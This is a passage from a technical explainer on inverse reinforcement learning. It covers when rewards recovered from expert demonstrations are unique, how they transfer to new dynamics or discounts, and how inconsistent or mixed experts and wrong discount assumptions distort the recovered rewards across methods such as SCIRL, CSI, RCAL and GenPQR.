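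Even if a state-only reward exists, it may not be unique. Call two states linked if an agent in some state can choose either of them as its next state. Cao and colleagues show that, for deterministic dynamics, the reward is unique up to an added constant exactly when such links connect all the states, directly or in a chain. L and R are linked because an agent in L can choose either. But suppose morning states lead only to afternoon states, and afternoon states only to morning states. Then no morning state is linked to an afternoon state. With a discount of 0.5, adding 1 to the reward of every morning state and subtracting 2 from that of every afternoon state would not change any decision.

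### Watching the expert in two environments

Cao and colleagues connect the problem of predicting behaviour under new conditions to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which warned that patterns in past behaviour may no longer hold after a policy change because people adapt their decisions to it. Predicting behaviour after such a change therefore requires knowing the rewards people actually face, not just any that fit their past behaviour.

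Their main positive result is that two environments are often enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. Suppose the same softmax reward-maximiser, or two with the same reward, acts under two different discounts or two different sets of dynamics. Each environment leaves one unknown number per state, but both must give the same reward for every state and action, so there is one equation per state-action pair and only two unknowns per state. The result holds if the environments differ enough for these equations to determine the unknowns. If no reward satisfies all the equations, the assumptions are wrong.

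The original and swapped versions of the two-state example do differ enough. If the 80 per cent expert earns 2.77 in R and nothing in L, it will choose "stay" in L 80 per cent of the time after the swap. If it instead earns 0.69 for its usual action and −0.69 for the other, it will still choose "move" 80 per cent of the time. A modest sample from the swapped environment would separate these two explanations, which no amount of data from the original could do.

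Observing the expert at two discounts also works here in principle, but it is less precise when the discounts are close together, because solving the equations involves dividing by their difference. With discounts of 0.5 and 0.51, solving for the offsets magnifies errors in the estimated log-probabilities roughly a hundredfold, compared with two or three times at 0.5 and 0.9. Cao and colleagues warn about this kind of instability, which matters for classifiers because their probabilities are never exact.

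### What the sizes of rewards can mean

Even with two environments, the reward is determined only up to an additive constant, and its unit is also arbitrary if the expert's temperature is unknown. We can then say that one difference in reward is twice as large as another, but not that one reward is twice as large as another. In the two-state example, a state-only reward contains a single difference, so there is no other difference to compare it with, and its size reflects only how consistently the expert chooses.

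Knowing the true rewards of two different outcomes would fix the constant and the unit. For example, a company's rewards could be expressed in money if staying out of a market earns nothing and the profit from one other option is known. For a large-margin classifier, the unit is only a training convention.

The table lists what each method needs to pass each test. For GenPQR and language models, near-optimality and uniqueness are defined with the entropy bonus included in the expert's objective.

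| Method | Near-optimality | Uniqueness | Ranking | Transfer | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIRL | Few classification errors, accurate feature expectations, good coverage | Expert's action strictly ahead in every state | True reward uses only the chosen features, and the choices fix their weights up to scale and a constant | Same as for ranking | Same, plus a known scale and constant |
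| CSI | Few classification errors, accurate regression | Expert's action strictly ahead in every state, exact regression | Score gaps proportional to the true gaps | Correct offsets as well | Same, plus a known scale |
| RCAL's implied reward | Few classification errors | Expert's action strictly ahead in every state | Score gaps proportional to the true gaps | Penalty happens to select the correct offsets | Same, plus a known scale |
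| GenPQR | Accurate probabilities | Accurate probabilities | Softmax expert | Softmax expert and a true normalisation | Same, plus a known temperature |
| Language-model logits | Accurate probabilities | Accurate probabilities | One softmax expert behind all the text, no discounting | Logits happen to have the correct offsets | Same, plus a known temperature |

Testing the classifier on held-out decisions also checks most of the first two columns. The conditions for ranking, transfer and magnitude mostly concern the expert's true reward, so checking them requires knowledge of the task or observations of the expert in other settings.

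### Experts who make mistakes or disagree

Real experts are inconsistent, and the type of classifier determines what becomes of the inconsistency. Suppose there are two actions and the expert takes the better one with probability $p$. For a lead $m$ between 0 and 1, the average large-margin loss is

$$p\,(1-m)+(1-p)(1+m),$$

which falls as $m$ grows whenever $p$ is above one half. Beyond a lead of 1, the loss only rises. If the penalty on the weights is negligible, the classifier therefore settles on a lead of exactly 1, whether the expert is right 60 or 99 per cent of the time. With three actions taken 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the time, raising the favourite's score increases the average loss, and the best solution is a three-way tie. The expert's mild preference then disappears from the reward altogether.

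A probabilistic classifier preserves how often each action was chosen, but those frequencies can have several causes. Suppose 60 per cent of the recorded decisions come from people who always head for R and 40 per cent from people who always head for L. GenPQR models the mixture as a single expert with a weak preference for R, worth 0.81 per step if the reward depends only on the state. This matches the group's overall choices but not the behaviour of any person in it. The large-margin classifier returns the same reward as if everyone had headed for R.

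Differences in the expert's error rate between states also matter. Suppose an expert stays in L 60 per cent of the time and in R 99 per cent of the time, and we use the log-probabilities as the reward. For a planner without an entropy bonus, staying in L for ever is worth −1.02 and moving to R and staying there is worth −0.93, so the planner leaves L, although the expert usually stays. Leaving is wrong if the expert simply makes more mistakes in L, but correct if the expert values randomness for its own sake, because such an expert stays in L partly to be able to choose at random there. CSI's calculation, which uses the best score in the next state instead of the soft value, would keep the agent in L.

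Skalse and Abate work out how each model of the expert can be wrong and still yield a useful reward. One model applies the softmax to ordinary optimal action values, as CSI's calculation on log-probabilities implicitly does. With this model, the recovered reward has the right optimal policies for any expert that tries every action and takes the best ones most often. It ranks the other policies correctly only if the expert's mistakes really follow a softmax, though the model's temperature may be wrong. With the entropy-bonus model behind GenPQR, the ranking is also correct if only the temperature is wrong, but not if the model has any other error.

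Near-indifferent experts are a problem for both models. If an expert chooses its preferred action 51 per cent of the time, its state-only reward is 0.08 higher in R than in L. If a classifier estimates 49 per cent instead, the reward is 0.08 lower in R and the ranking is reversed. In a sample of 100 decisions from one state, the preferred action has about a 38 per cent chance of being in the minority. The error bound that van der Laan and colleagues proved for GenPQR still holds, because the rewards have changed by only 0.16, but a small numerical error can reverse the inferred preferences. Considering only rewards above a minimum size does not help, as Skalse and Abate show, because shaping can make a reward large without making any preference stronger.

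Systematic mistakes are harder to detect. Suppose an expert wants to be in R but never learned to leave L, so it stays in whichever state it is in. CSI fits this behavior perfectly by rewarding staying. SCIRL cannot fit it with a state-only reward, because staying in L requires a higher reward in L and staying in R requires a higher reward in R. The resulting classification errors are a useful warning, but they don't show whether the expert is making a mistake or dislikes moving enough to stay in L.

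Lazzati and colleagues consider analysts who know a range for the gap between the expert's value and the best possible value. The candidate rewards are then those whose gap lies in that range. For the expert who always stays, a range of 0.4 to 0.6 allows the reward of 0 in L and 1 in R, under which the expert averages 1 and the best policy averages 1.5. It excludes constant rewards, whose gap is zero. But a reward of 1 in L and 0 in R also has a gap of 0.5, so the range doesn't determine which state the expert prefers.

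Finally, the analyst may be wrong about the discount. If the expert uses $\gamma$ and the analyst uses $\gamma'$, CSI's reward for an action changes by $(\gamma-\gamma')$ times the expected best score in the next state. Arbitrary offsets can make that score very large, so a small error in the discount can produce a large error in the reward. Planning in the original environment with the same wrong discount still returns the classifier's choices, so the error doesn't show until someone uses the reward elsewhere.

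Human experts may not have a fixed discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so the value of a reward drops steeply over short delays and more slowly afterwards. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) prove that the observed behaviour of such agents is generally not enough to identify even the correct optimal policy.

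### Good enough for a purpose

A recovered reward can be useful without being unique. Skalse and Abate (2024) say that a use tolerates the ambiguity if all the rewards that would have produced the same behaviour lead to the same result. Any reward that passes the uniqueness test is enough to reproduce the expert in the same environment, and comparing other policies there requires only a reward that passes the ranking test. According to van der Laan and colleagues, exact recovery matters only for predictions under new dynamics or discounts, and for interpreting the reward itself.

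This argument is sound, but ambiguity in the reward matters least when the goal is to reproduce the expert in the original environment, and a classifier may be enough for that. The main reasons to recover a reward are to use it in a changed environment and to find out what the expert wants, and these uses tolerate the least ambiguity.

Skalse and Abate prove that if an application does not tolerate the ambiguity, no rule for picking one of the candidate rewards can guarantee the right answer for every possible true reward. RCAL favors rewards that are mostly zero, which can help if the true reward is also mostly zero, but the help then comes from knowing this about the expert's reward.

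The intended use of a reward can also change after it has been recovered. A table of rewards does not record the dynamics, discount or normalisation behind it, and the action-based table showed no problem until the actions were swapped. One safeguard is to repeat the analysis with several rewards that explain the expert equally well. If the action-based reward leads the agent to L and the state-only reward leads it to R, the demonstrations do not determine where the agent should go.
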